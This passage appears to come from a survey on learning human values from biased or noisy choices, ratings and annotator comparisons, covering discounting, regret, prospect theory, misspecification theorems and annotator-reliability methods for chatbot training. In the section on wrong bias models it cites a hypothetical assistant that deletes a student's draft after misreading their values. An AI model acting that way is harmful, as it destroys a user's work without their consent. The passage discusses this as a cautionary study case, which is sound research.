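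The researchers wrote a program that considered different values, levels of impatience and amounts of random error, as well as whether the walker foresees temptation and which places they believe are open. From Alice's route, the program inferred that she either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. When a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, the program found another possible explanation for her detour, that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

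This kind of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion than counting choices. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. A model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to an even split, so it's weak evidence that people draw the same conclusion.

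People's explanations of single trips support the program better. When people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. When they knew neither, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one particular shop. For both Alice's route and Beth's, the three explanations people gave most often were also the three to which the program assigned the highest probability. This shows that the program's inferences roughly match those of onlookers, but onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgement.

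The method applies easily to reports, because the questions about $100 and $110 are requests for stated preferences. Suppose Ana turns down a flat whose new kitchen will be ready in a month. She may not care about kitchens, or she may be impatient. Asking her to compare similar flats that both become available next year would help the assistant tell which. However, the formula only describes how her answers change with delay, not whether her patient or impatient answer is closer to what she values.

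False beliefs matter for reports too. Suppose Ana picks the distant flat, which saves her €120 a month but adds 20 minutes to her commute. If she thinks it adds only 3 minutes, her choice is little evidence of how she would trade €120 against 20 minutes. An assistant that knows about her mistake can use the 3 minutes when it infers her preferences, and then judge new flats by their real travel times.

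### What people compare

A respondent model can also go wrong about what people consider when they compare options. To train robots, developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call the shortfall regret. When actions have certain outcomes,

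regret of a clip = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that someone could still earn from that point by acting perfectly. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses regret in place of value:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of b − regret of a)))

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. To reach the destination, the van must lose at least 3 more points after the first clip and 7 after the second. The regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

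The choice of model also affects what we can learn from comparisons. Under the standard model, adding two points to every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length. This ambiguity was harmless when the assistant was choosing among Ana's flats, but here it turns a penalty of one point per step into a gain of one point, so the van's best plan is never to arrive. Regret does change when the best plan changes. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model are enough to identify the best behaviour. They also gave cases where comparisons based on summed reward are not enough.

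To find out which model describes people better, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They first taught participants what everything in the delivery task was worth, such as $50 for reaching the destination and a $50 loss for hitting a sheep, so the researchers knew the values behind the answers. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The improvement was small, but when the system had few comparisons to learn from, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often. With the largest samples, both models led to near-perfect driving.

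*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people answer according to regret but the designer assumes summed reward, the fitted numbers measure how each action compares with the best one available, not how much reward it brings. Those numbers depend on the situation in which people judged the clips, so they could mislead a system that uses them in a different situation.

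For chatbots, the two models often make the same prediction, because two replies to the same prompt have the same starting point and, if the conversation ends there, neither leads to any further gain. The predictions can differ when the conversation continues, since a clarifying question may have little value in itself but leave the user in a much better position. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which also tries training people to answer in line with a chosen model, notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models is consistent with either assumption.

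### Small risks and large losses

Many real options have uncertain outcomes, and people tend to give small risks more weight than their probability warrants. Losses also loom larger than gains of the same size. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, puts both tendencies into formulas. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, combined the theory with the Bradley–Terry model. For a loss of size x with probability p, their version uses

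felt value of the loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

weight on the probability = exp(−(−ln p)^0.69)

where the numbers are Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. A gain of size x has a felt value of only x^0.88.

Suppose that moving again would be as bad for Ana as losing €1,000, and that there is a 1% chance that one landlord will sell and she will have to move. The average loss is €10, but the formula gives the 1% chance a weight of 5.7%, so Ana would pay about €38 to avoid it. An assistant that assumed she weighs risks by their true probabilities would conclude that moving costs her 38/0.01, or about €3,800. It would then be willing to spend €1,900 to protect her from a 50% chance of moving, although she would pay only about €410. It would have mistaken her attitude to small risks for a strong dislike of moving.

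Tung and colleagues tested for this error with simulated people who compared a robot's possible movements through a crowd, where collisions are rare but serious. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed people used true probabilities. The first learner improved steadily with more comparisons, while the second stayed at a higher level of error. When the simulated people used true probabilities, the second learner did better, because the first had to estimate parameters it did not need. The experiment shows that the match between model and respondent matters, but it does not show which model fits real people judging robots, because all the respondents were simulated.

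### When a bias makes values easier to learn

A perfectly rational person may be harder to learn from than a biased one. Ana's random mistakes help her assistant because their frequency indicates how strongly she prefers one option over another.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect with systematic biases. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over chance. An observer that knew the exact bias tried to infer each person's rewards from their actions. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality let the observer learn more about the rewards than it could from a perfectly rational person.

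A driving simulation shows why. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way whatever they valued, so the observer typically gave their true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a great deal about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. The typical probability for three-step planners rose to 50%, because their decisions, though worse, depended more on what they wanted.

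The same could be true of reports. If hunger made people overrate restaurants in proportion to how much they like the food, hungry people's ratings would separate favourites from decent places more clearly. But this benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated the biased people as rational apart from random mistakes, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

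### What a wrong model costs

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) show how assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In their example, a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still finishes late. The student has underestimated how long writing takes, but an assistant that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

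A wrong assumption about which options someone had can be just as damaging. Suppose Ana picks a flat after seeing two, but the assistant believes she also saw a third that was cheaper and closer to work. It would conclude that she likes high rent or long commutes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that in the most extreme case, such an error makes a learner update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. It also found that some errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure can favour the assumptions that would do less harm if wrong.

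No model of how people answer will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly the harm grows as a model gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one. The pessimistic answer is a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about their behaviour and still lead to a huge error about their values.

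The proof relies on a contrived kind of person, but slider ratings can illustrate a version of it. Suppose people with one unusual set of values mark a particular tiny stretch of the slider 1% of the time, while the designer's model gives everyone a one-in-a-million chance of marking it. The model is wrong about only one in a hundred of these people's answers. But if a respondent marks that stretch, the answer is 10,000 times as probable for someone with the unusual values, and the model leaves out this difference entirely. The theorem in effect puts the odd habit exactly where the data happen to fall, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice.

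Hong and colleagues' optimistic result rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that the probability of each answer changes smoothly with the person's values and has a single peak. Then

average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / s) × average error in the respondent model

where s measures how sharply the answers distinguish one set of values from another. The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Because the error in the values is squared, cutting the model's error to a quarter halves the bound on the typical error in the values.

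In Ana's case, a small error in the assumed bias causes only a small error in the estimated weights. Suppose the assistant assumes no bonus for being listed first, but the true bonus is 0.1. Then the true r is 1.3 rather than the estimated 1.5, and the true c is 0.9 rather than 1. Her true weights are 59 and 41, close to the assistant's estimate of 60 and 40. Doubling the bonus doubles the errors in r and c.

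To test whether the optimistic result also holds for real people, the researchers had ten people land a simulated spacecraft. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. A learner that assumed skilled piloting would infer that they had meant to land short. As the researchers gave the learner increasingly accurate models of how these people flew, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one game, and the learner had to infer only a single number from people's actions.

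### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions leave the result intact. Their work concerns actions and unlimited data. They measured success by whether the learned reward function ranks every possible plan in the same order as the true one, or at least agrees about which plans are best:

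| Assumed model of the person | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best plans |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Acts better more often, with rationality parameter β | A wrong β | Any error, if the best actions are still the most common ones |

A wrong β is also harmless in comparisons, because it only stretches or shrinks the fitted values. And if Ana picks the better flat more than half the time in every pair, most of her answers for each pair will be right, whatever the exact percentages. Trade-offs are less secure because they depend on those percentages. The guarantee that a wrong β is harmless also requires β to be the same in every situation. Horter and colleagues instead adjust β for each comparison according to how likely a bias seems.

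Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper also showed that the learner needs to know exactly how much the person discounts the future. They supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even the smallest error about the discount rate, or about how actions affect the world, can make the learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

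The reason is that some large rewards and penalties cancel out only at one discount rate. For example, a place might give 9,800 points on entry and deduct 10,000 on leaving one step later. If each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty to 98% of its value, the deduction counts as 9,800 on entry, so the two cancel. For a learner that assumes 98%, a reward function therefore fits the person's behaviour equally well with or without these two amounts. But if the person's true figure is 99%, the deduction counts as 9,900, and adding the two amounts makes entering the place 100 points worse, which could easily outweigh everything the person cares about.

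A designer can avoid this problem, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, by ruling out such strange reward functions in advance, provided the true one is not ruled out too. The problem arises only when decisions unfold over several steps, so it does not affect a single comparison between two flats.

They also proved in 2024 that a tiny change in observed behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of the inferred values, and this result does carry over to comparisons. If A leads B by 0.01, a person picks A 50.25% of the time, and if B leads by the same amount, 49.75%. A bias of half a percentage point would turn one into the other. The reversal hardly matters if the person barely cares which they get, but, as before, the same percentages could come from someone who cares a lot and answers carelessly.

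Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and never establish how often their smoothness condition holds. They also consider squared error a poor measure, because doubling every reward produces a large squared error without changing any decision, while reversing a set of very small rewards produces a tiny squared error and changes every decision. These criticisms are fair, but the two groups also ask different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee when almost any reward function is possible, whereas Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average when a few numbers describe a person's values. Ana's two weights are closer to the case Hong and colleagues study, and a neural network that scores any possible chatbot reply is closer to the one Skalse and Abate study.

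Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a partly correct model of the bias often helps. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random slips. An observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better. An assistant therefore needs to know that Ana's problem is impatience, but it may not need to know whether her k is 0.2 or 0.3.

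### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know which bias people have could try to learn it. The impossibility theorem means that data on behaviour alone won't be enough, so Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would help. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

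| | Learning from known tasks | Learning everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | The designer knows what the person wants in some tasks | The person is close to rational |
| Step 1 | Train a neural network to predict the person's actions from the known rewards | Train the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent |
| Step 2 | Keep the network fixed and find the rewards that best explain the person's actions in other tasks | Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's actions |

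The near-rationality assumption rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what they pursue. It proved essential in the second algorithm, which inferred almost worthless rewards when the researchers skipped the rational starting point.

They tested both algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around a grid, some of whom also made random slips. The scores below are the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The second column gives scores for a method that assumes rationality and calculates plans exactly, without a neural network.

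| Simulated person | Rationality assumed, exact planning | Learned from known tasks | Learned all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98% | 87% | 89% |
| Gives in to temptation | 96% | 91% | 88% |
| Gives in to temptation, with random slips | 48% | 99% | 76% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% | 87% |
| Overconfident, with random slips | 9% | 79% | 86% |
| Average of all 12 | 72% | 90% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues called their 2019 findings mixed. When people made no random slips, assuming rationality usually worked better than learning the bias, even for people who were not rational. The neural network was an imperfect planner, and its errors outweighed the gains from learning about the bias. Learning the bias worked clearly better when people did make random slips, but in many of those cases a simple allowance for noise would have recovered much of the difference. The researchers concluded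 that designers needed a middle way between learning everything and assuming a particular bias.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later removed the main technical obstacle by not modelling how the person plans. The method trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples for which the reward function is known. On Shah and colleagues' test, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

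This approach also works when the behaviour is not an attempt to do the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. The system inferred rewards from these gestures that were good enough to train another robot to do the task. That robot closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the observed behaviour made no progress.

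Consistent errors did little damage, even when they were extreme. If the arm always reached for a point a fixed distance from the goal, the system learned to correct for the offset. Random errors were harder to deal with because they removed information about the goal. With enough known cases, then, a steady bias is easier to correct than noise. Averaging reports has the opposite effect, since it reduces noise but leaves bias in place.

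These experiments needed a lot of data. The full training set had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In a harder version of the same picking task, cutting the number of tasks to 80 reduced average progress towards the goal from 78% to 50%, and cutting the labels to 100 per task as well reduced it to 2%. With that same small dataset, average progress on a simpler reaching task was still 50%. All the people in these tests were simulated, and every example consisted of actions.

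Schwarzer and colleagues proved that their method gives the best estimate the behaviour allows, given a flexible enough network and unlimited data. The proof requires new cases to come from the same mixture as the training cases, both in how people behave and in what they value.

Suppose people rate flats 10 points too high on average, with random errors of typically 10 points either way. In the training data, the flats' true values average 50 and typically vary by 10. If someone rates a flat at 70, removing the bias gives 60. But ratings that high are partly due to random error, because most flats are worth about 50, so the best estimate is 55, halfway between 50 and 60. If the system is then used for people who rate in the same way but whose flats are typically worth 70 to them, the best estimate for a rating of 70 is 65, but the system will still give 55.

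A designer can avoid this error by learning how values lead to ratings, much as Shah and colleagues' first algorithm learns how values lead to actions. The designer could then keep the learned bias of 10 points and replace only the assumption about typical values. However, the designer needs a second step to work back from ratings to values, and that step caused much of the trouble in 2019.

### Where known cases could come from

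Researchers know what a simulated person values because they write the reward function. To learn what a real person values, they need a method that doesn't rely on the reports they are trying to correct. Chan and colleagues pointed out that asking people for their true rewards and using the answers to study bias is circular, because any bias in the answers becomes part of the standard for measuring it.

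Researchers can assign people values instead of asking what they value, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery task. A person paid real money for each successful delivery has a clear reason to want deliveries, so their departures from the best answer show how they make mistakes. This works well for errors in planning or handling risk. It is less likely to capture errors about things people care about personally, because the delivery task doesn't involve their self-image or childhood memories.

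A designer can also identify some errors by checking facts. If a chatbot user asserts something false, and annotators are supposed to reward accuracy, then preferring the reply that agrees with the user is an error. The designer could measure this tendency on factual questions and correct for it on questions of morality or taste, where nobody can check the answer. But the tendency may differ between these kinds of questions. It also differed between the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, so a correction learned from Chatbot Arena's voters on invalid moral and interpersonal claims would have made Community Alignment's data worse.

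Designers can use real payments to correct hypothetical ones. If people say they would pay €121 for things they actually buy for €100, a designer can divide their stated amounts by 1.21. This assumes that what people pay is what the thing is worth to them, which is a normative assumption. The correction also has to fit the product, since people overstate more for some goods than for others. Designers would need the correction most for goods that nobody can buy, such as a protected wetland, but there is least evidence for those goods.

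Sometimes a designer can know that two options are equally good without knowing how good either is. Ana's assistant could show her two identical flats and count how often she picks the one listed first. If she picks it 62% of the time, the formula gives a bonus of 0.5, which would correct her weights to 50 and 50.

But Ana has no reason to think hard about a choice between identical flats, so she may simply take the first. When the flats differ, she may read both listings carefully. Suppose the bonus in her real choices was only 0.1. Her true weights are then 59 and 41, and without correction the assistant would have estimated 60 and 40. The bias it corrected for was real and accurately measured, but in the wrong setting, so the correction made its estimate much worse.

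Shah and colleagues recognised this problem in their own method, which assumes that a person plans in the same way across tasks. They called this a strong assumption because people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of decision. A designer can test it by measuring the bias in several kinds of known case and checking whether its size in some predicts its size in the others. For Ana, the assistant could try pairs of flats that are identical except that one is slightly cheaper. If the bonus shrinks as the difference in rent grows, the assistant should not apply the figure from identical flats to her harder choices.

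## Discounting unreliable reports and pooling many people's answers

Ana's assistant has only Ana to learn from, so it needs a model of her biases. A chatbot developer can ask hundreds of people the same question and hope their errors cancel out. Where errors remain, the developer can give less weight to answers that look unreliable, but an answer may look unreliable only because the person's values are unusual.

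### When a crowd corrects its members

Suppose 101 annotators judge which of two replies is more accurate, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 11 annotators, the figure is about 75%.

Now suppose the false reply contains an impressive statistic, which lowers each annotator's chance of being right to 40%. The majority of 101 is then right only about 2% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further. Such a misleading cue will usually affect only some questions. If it affects one in ten, the majority is right about 88% of the time overall, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

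Pooling can also remove a bias that averaging one person's answers would not. If some annotators always favour longer replies and equally many favour shorter ones just as strongly, their biases cancel, but any bias the annotators have in common remains.

### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) reports that their method has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since.

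The method estimates each person's accuracy from how often people agree with each other. Suppose Cara is right 90% of the time, and Dan and Eve are each right 60% of the time. Cara and Dan agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of comparisons. Cara and Eve also agree 58% of the time, but Dan and Eve agree only 52% of the time. Someone who saw only these three agreement rates could calculate the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%.

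However, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement. The designer rules them out by assuming that annotators are mostly better than chance, but a shared cue can make that assumption false. The 101 people who are each right 40% of the time agree as often as people who are each right 60% of the time, so the method would rate them 60% reliable and accept their mistakes as correct.

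With many annotators, a computer starts from rough guesses and alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the right answers from the current accuracies. Suppose Cara picks reply A, while Dan and Eve pick B. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. If the two replies started out equally likely to be better, the probability that A is better is now 80%, even though most people picked B.
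2. It re-estimates each person's accuracy as the average probability that their answers were right. This comparison adds 0.8 of a right answer to Cara's record and 0.2 to Dan's and Eve's.

The computer stops when the estimates settle. The full method also records which mistakes each person makes, so it can allow for someone who calls too many comparisons a tie.

All this assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, one person's answer gives no information about another's. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally don't know each other and often live far apart. That makes copying unlikely, but strangers who read the same impressive statistic can still make the same mistake.

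*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people made 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies. The average reliability score was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for guessing among A, B and a tie. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so they are weak evidence of those people's ability. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them. Counting everyone's vote equally produced ties in 12% of comparisons.

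Huang and colleagues also gave less influence to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. They then trained chatbots on the resulting data and had AI judges compare the replies with those of a reference model. For one chatbot, the win rate after adjusting for length rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, it was 35.8%, so the estimates accounted for most of the gain. On another test, a second chatbot's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Better scores from an AI judge are useful evidence, but they don't show that the people whose answers lost influence were wrong.

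Agreement between annotators is no help when only one person has judged each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the chatbot being trained as a second opinion. The probability that an annotator's label is right is

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

where η is the annotator's estimated reliability and p is the probability that the chatbot's current preferences give to the annotator's choice. Suppose p is 0.2. If η is 0.9, w is 69%, so the label still counts mostly as the annotator gave it. If η is 0.6, w is 27%, and training pushes the chatbot mainly towards the reply the annotator rejected. The annotator's new reliability is the average w across their labels.

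On MultiPref, this raised one chatbot's adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added errors to them, and the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. The researchers also prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the chatbot's preferences are already perfectly calibrated, but they warn that a badly misaligned chatbot could cause the method to rate the wrong labels as reliable.

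### Choosing whom to ask

A model can also represent reliability by giving each annotator their own β. Suppose two annotators share the same values, but one picks A over B 73% of the time and the other 62%. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so the second annotator's β is half the first's. The comparison depends on the annotators having the same values, because a single person's β cannot be separated from the scale of their values.

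Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that the designer already knows each person's β and can choose whom to ask. For each person, the algorithm calculates how each of the two possible answers would change its estimate of the values, and how much error would remain on average. It then selects the person whose answer would leave the least error on average.

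The best person to ask isn't always the most rational one, for the same reason that Ana's occasional mistakes help her assistant. Suppose the designer knows that A is better than B, but not whether its lead is 0.5 or 2. Someone with a β of 1 will pick B 38% of the time if the lead is 0.5 and 12% of the time if it is 2. If they pick B, the odds that the lead is 0.5 rather than 2 roughly triple. If the designer doesn't know which option is better, a more rational person may be better to ask.

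### When different values look like errors

These methods assume that all annotators are trying to report the same thing. Suppose 80 annotators like brief replies and 20 like detailed ones. Because of this, the two groups want different replies in a quarter of the comparisons, and they want the same reply in the rest. Each person answers according to their own values 90% of the time.

If the method takes the majority's preference as the truth, it will rate the 80 as 90% accurate. It will rate the other 20 as 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% accurate, although they make no more mistakes than anyone else. The Dawid–Skene method in effect weights each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, which are 2.2 for the majority and 0.85 for the minority. The minority's share of the weight therefore falls from 20% to about 9%, including on the comparisons where they were already outvoted.

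If the difference decided every comparison, the method would rate the minority as 10% accurate. It would then count their votes for detailed replies as evidence that the brief ones were better. A designer who fits a positive β to each person would find that the minority's β was close to zero and would ignore their votes.

Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary of conflicting answers, and say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer. That description is reasonable, but their method still scores people by how well their answers match the estimate.

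One alternative is to estimate each person's values or rating habits separately. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a reward model fitted to everyone at once describes an average rater who matches no individual. It recommends partial pooling, which combines a person's own record with the group's. Suppose people's typical ratings vary by about 10 points, and a single rating contains about 20 points of random error. If one person's ratings average 80 and the group's average 60, the best estimate of that person's typical rating is 70 after four ratings and 78 after 36. As an unusual person gives more ratings, their estimate moves away from the group average, instead of their ratings losing influence.

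A designer can also check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure of inconsistency on PluriHarms. This measure is appealing because someone with rare values can still be consistent, but filtering by it may remove people who draw finer distinctions.

### What pooled comparisons measure

Many developers fit a single reward model whose input doesn't include who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, mood, and understanding of the instructions.

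They prove that when people compare all pairs equally often, the standard fit of the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total. An option with more wins therefore gets a higher value, whichever options it beat.

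The proof of a related result includes an example with three options, which can stand for three chatbot replies and 100 users:

| Reply | Value to 60 users | Value to 30 users | Value to 10 users | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Reply A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. But B ranks first in the fitted values, about 0.15 ahead of A, because it beats C by 90 to 10. That gap implies that people choose B over A 54% of the time, but only 40% do. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first.

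Pooling ranks options by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the pattern differs. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of users would choose a reply worth 0 over it, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

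No method of fitting these comparisons can always identify the reply with the higher average value. Suppose half of users gain 3 from a reply and half lose 1, so it is worth 1 on average. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it is worth −1 on average. If everyone picks what is better for them, the reply wins half its comparisons against a reply worth 0 to everyone, in both populations. The data are identical, but the first reply is the better choice by average value only in the first population.

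The average isn't always the best standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme values, and that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide can be dangerous.

### Scores that include disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model learns an average μ and a spread σ for each reply. The chance that people prefer a to b is then

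P(a over b) = Φ((μ of a − μ of b) / √(σ² of a + σ² of b))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. A large spread makes the result of a comparison less certain, even with unlimited data.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Since the prompts often revealed which question the annotators had been answering, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the other standard. They then measured how much of the variation in value depended on the reply and how much on hidden context. The reply accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, so the method detected the conflict even though it was given no information about it.

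The researchers also used the range to make the reward model more cautious. They gave it 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other was harmful. The table compares a standard reward model with one that learned the probabilities of ten possible scores:

| Trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
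|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten possible scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, judged near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its learned range. A harmful reply may score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its low end is worse than that of a safe refusal. Judging replies by the average of the range instead made the model slightly more likely to prefer harmful ones.

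The same caution would work against low-income students. The Pell Grant information has slightly negative value for most users, so the low end of its range is below that of a reply worth 0 to everyone. A developer can see from the range that users disagree about the information, but still has to find out why before deciding whose preference should count.

### Using another model to flag bias

Instead of judging the person, a developer can judge each answer. Horter and colleagues ask an AI model to estimate D, the chance that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β for that comparison:

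β = logistic(k × (θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, β is 0.95 when D is 0.2 and 0.05 when D is 0.8.

Suppose three annotators pick a biased answer, for which D is 0.8, and one picks the correct answer, for which D is 0.2. If β is 1 for everyone, the fitted model puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the adjusted values of β, the correct answer leads by about 2.6. The three biased choices hardly affect the result, because their β is close to zero.

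Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of puzzles about cognitive biases. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a woman who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. For each training question, the researchers created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a chatbot, and measured how often the chatbot answered new questions correctly:

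| Training | CogBias (2,900 test questions) | BRU (21 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Same β for every comparison, or a random β | About 2% | 9–10% |
| β adjusted for suspected bias | 68% | 49% |

The choice of fixed β made no difference, because lowering β for every comparison only stretches the fitted values and leaves the majority's answer first. The adjusted method's accuracy on CogBias fell to 54% with five biased labels for every correct one, and rose to 83% with equal numbers of each.

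Judging the chosen answer, and not just the question, was important. In a test on BRU, lowering β for every answer to a question likely to provoke bias gave 9% accuracy, about the same as a fixed β, while judging only the chosen answer gave 55%. A correct answer to the Linda problem is especially informative, and the developer would lose that information by discounting every answer to it.

The experiment is less informative about real annotators because the researchers constructed the biased labels themselves. Each pair contained one correct answer and one chosen to display a bias, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. On BRU, the AI model that flagged bias told the two apart 98% of the time, so it could already identify nearly all the answers that the chatbot was being trained to give. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn these answers through β,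 even when most labels favor the biased ones.

The detector for CogBias was weaker, and for some biases it consistently picked the wrong answer as biased. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these biases and reverse the detector's judgements on them. After this calibration, it was right 82% of the time. The results depended heavily on its accuracy. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, the trained chatbot did over 80 percentage points better than with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the chatbot did at most one point better.

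Probability puzzles have right answers to calibrate against, but many questions about values may not. If annotators prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, a detector might classify this as a bias towards flattery, although some of them may value gentleness. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That defence is strongest for errors like the one in the Linda problem, which people can usually see once someone explains it.

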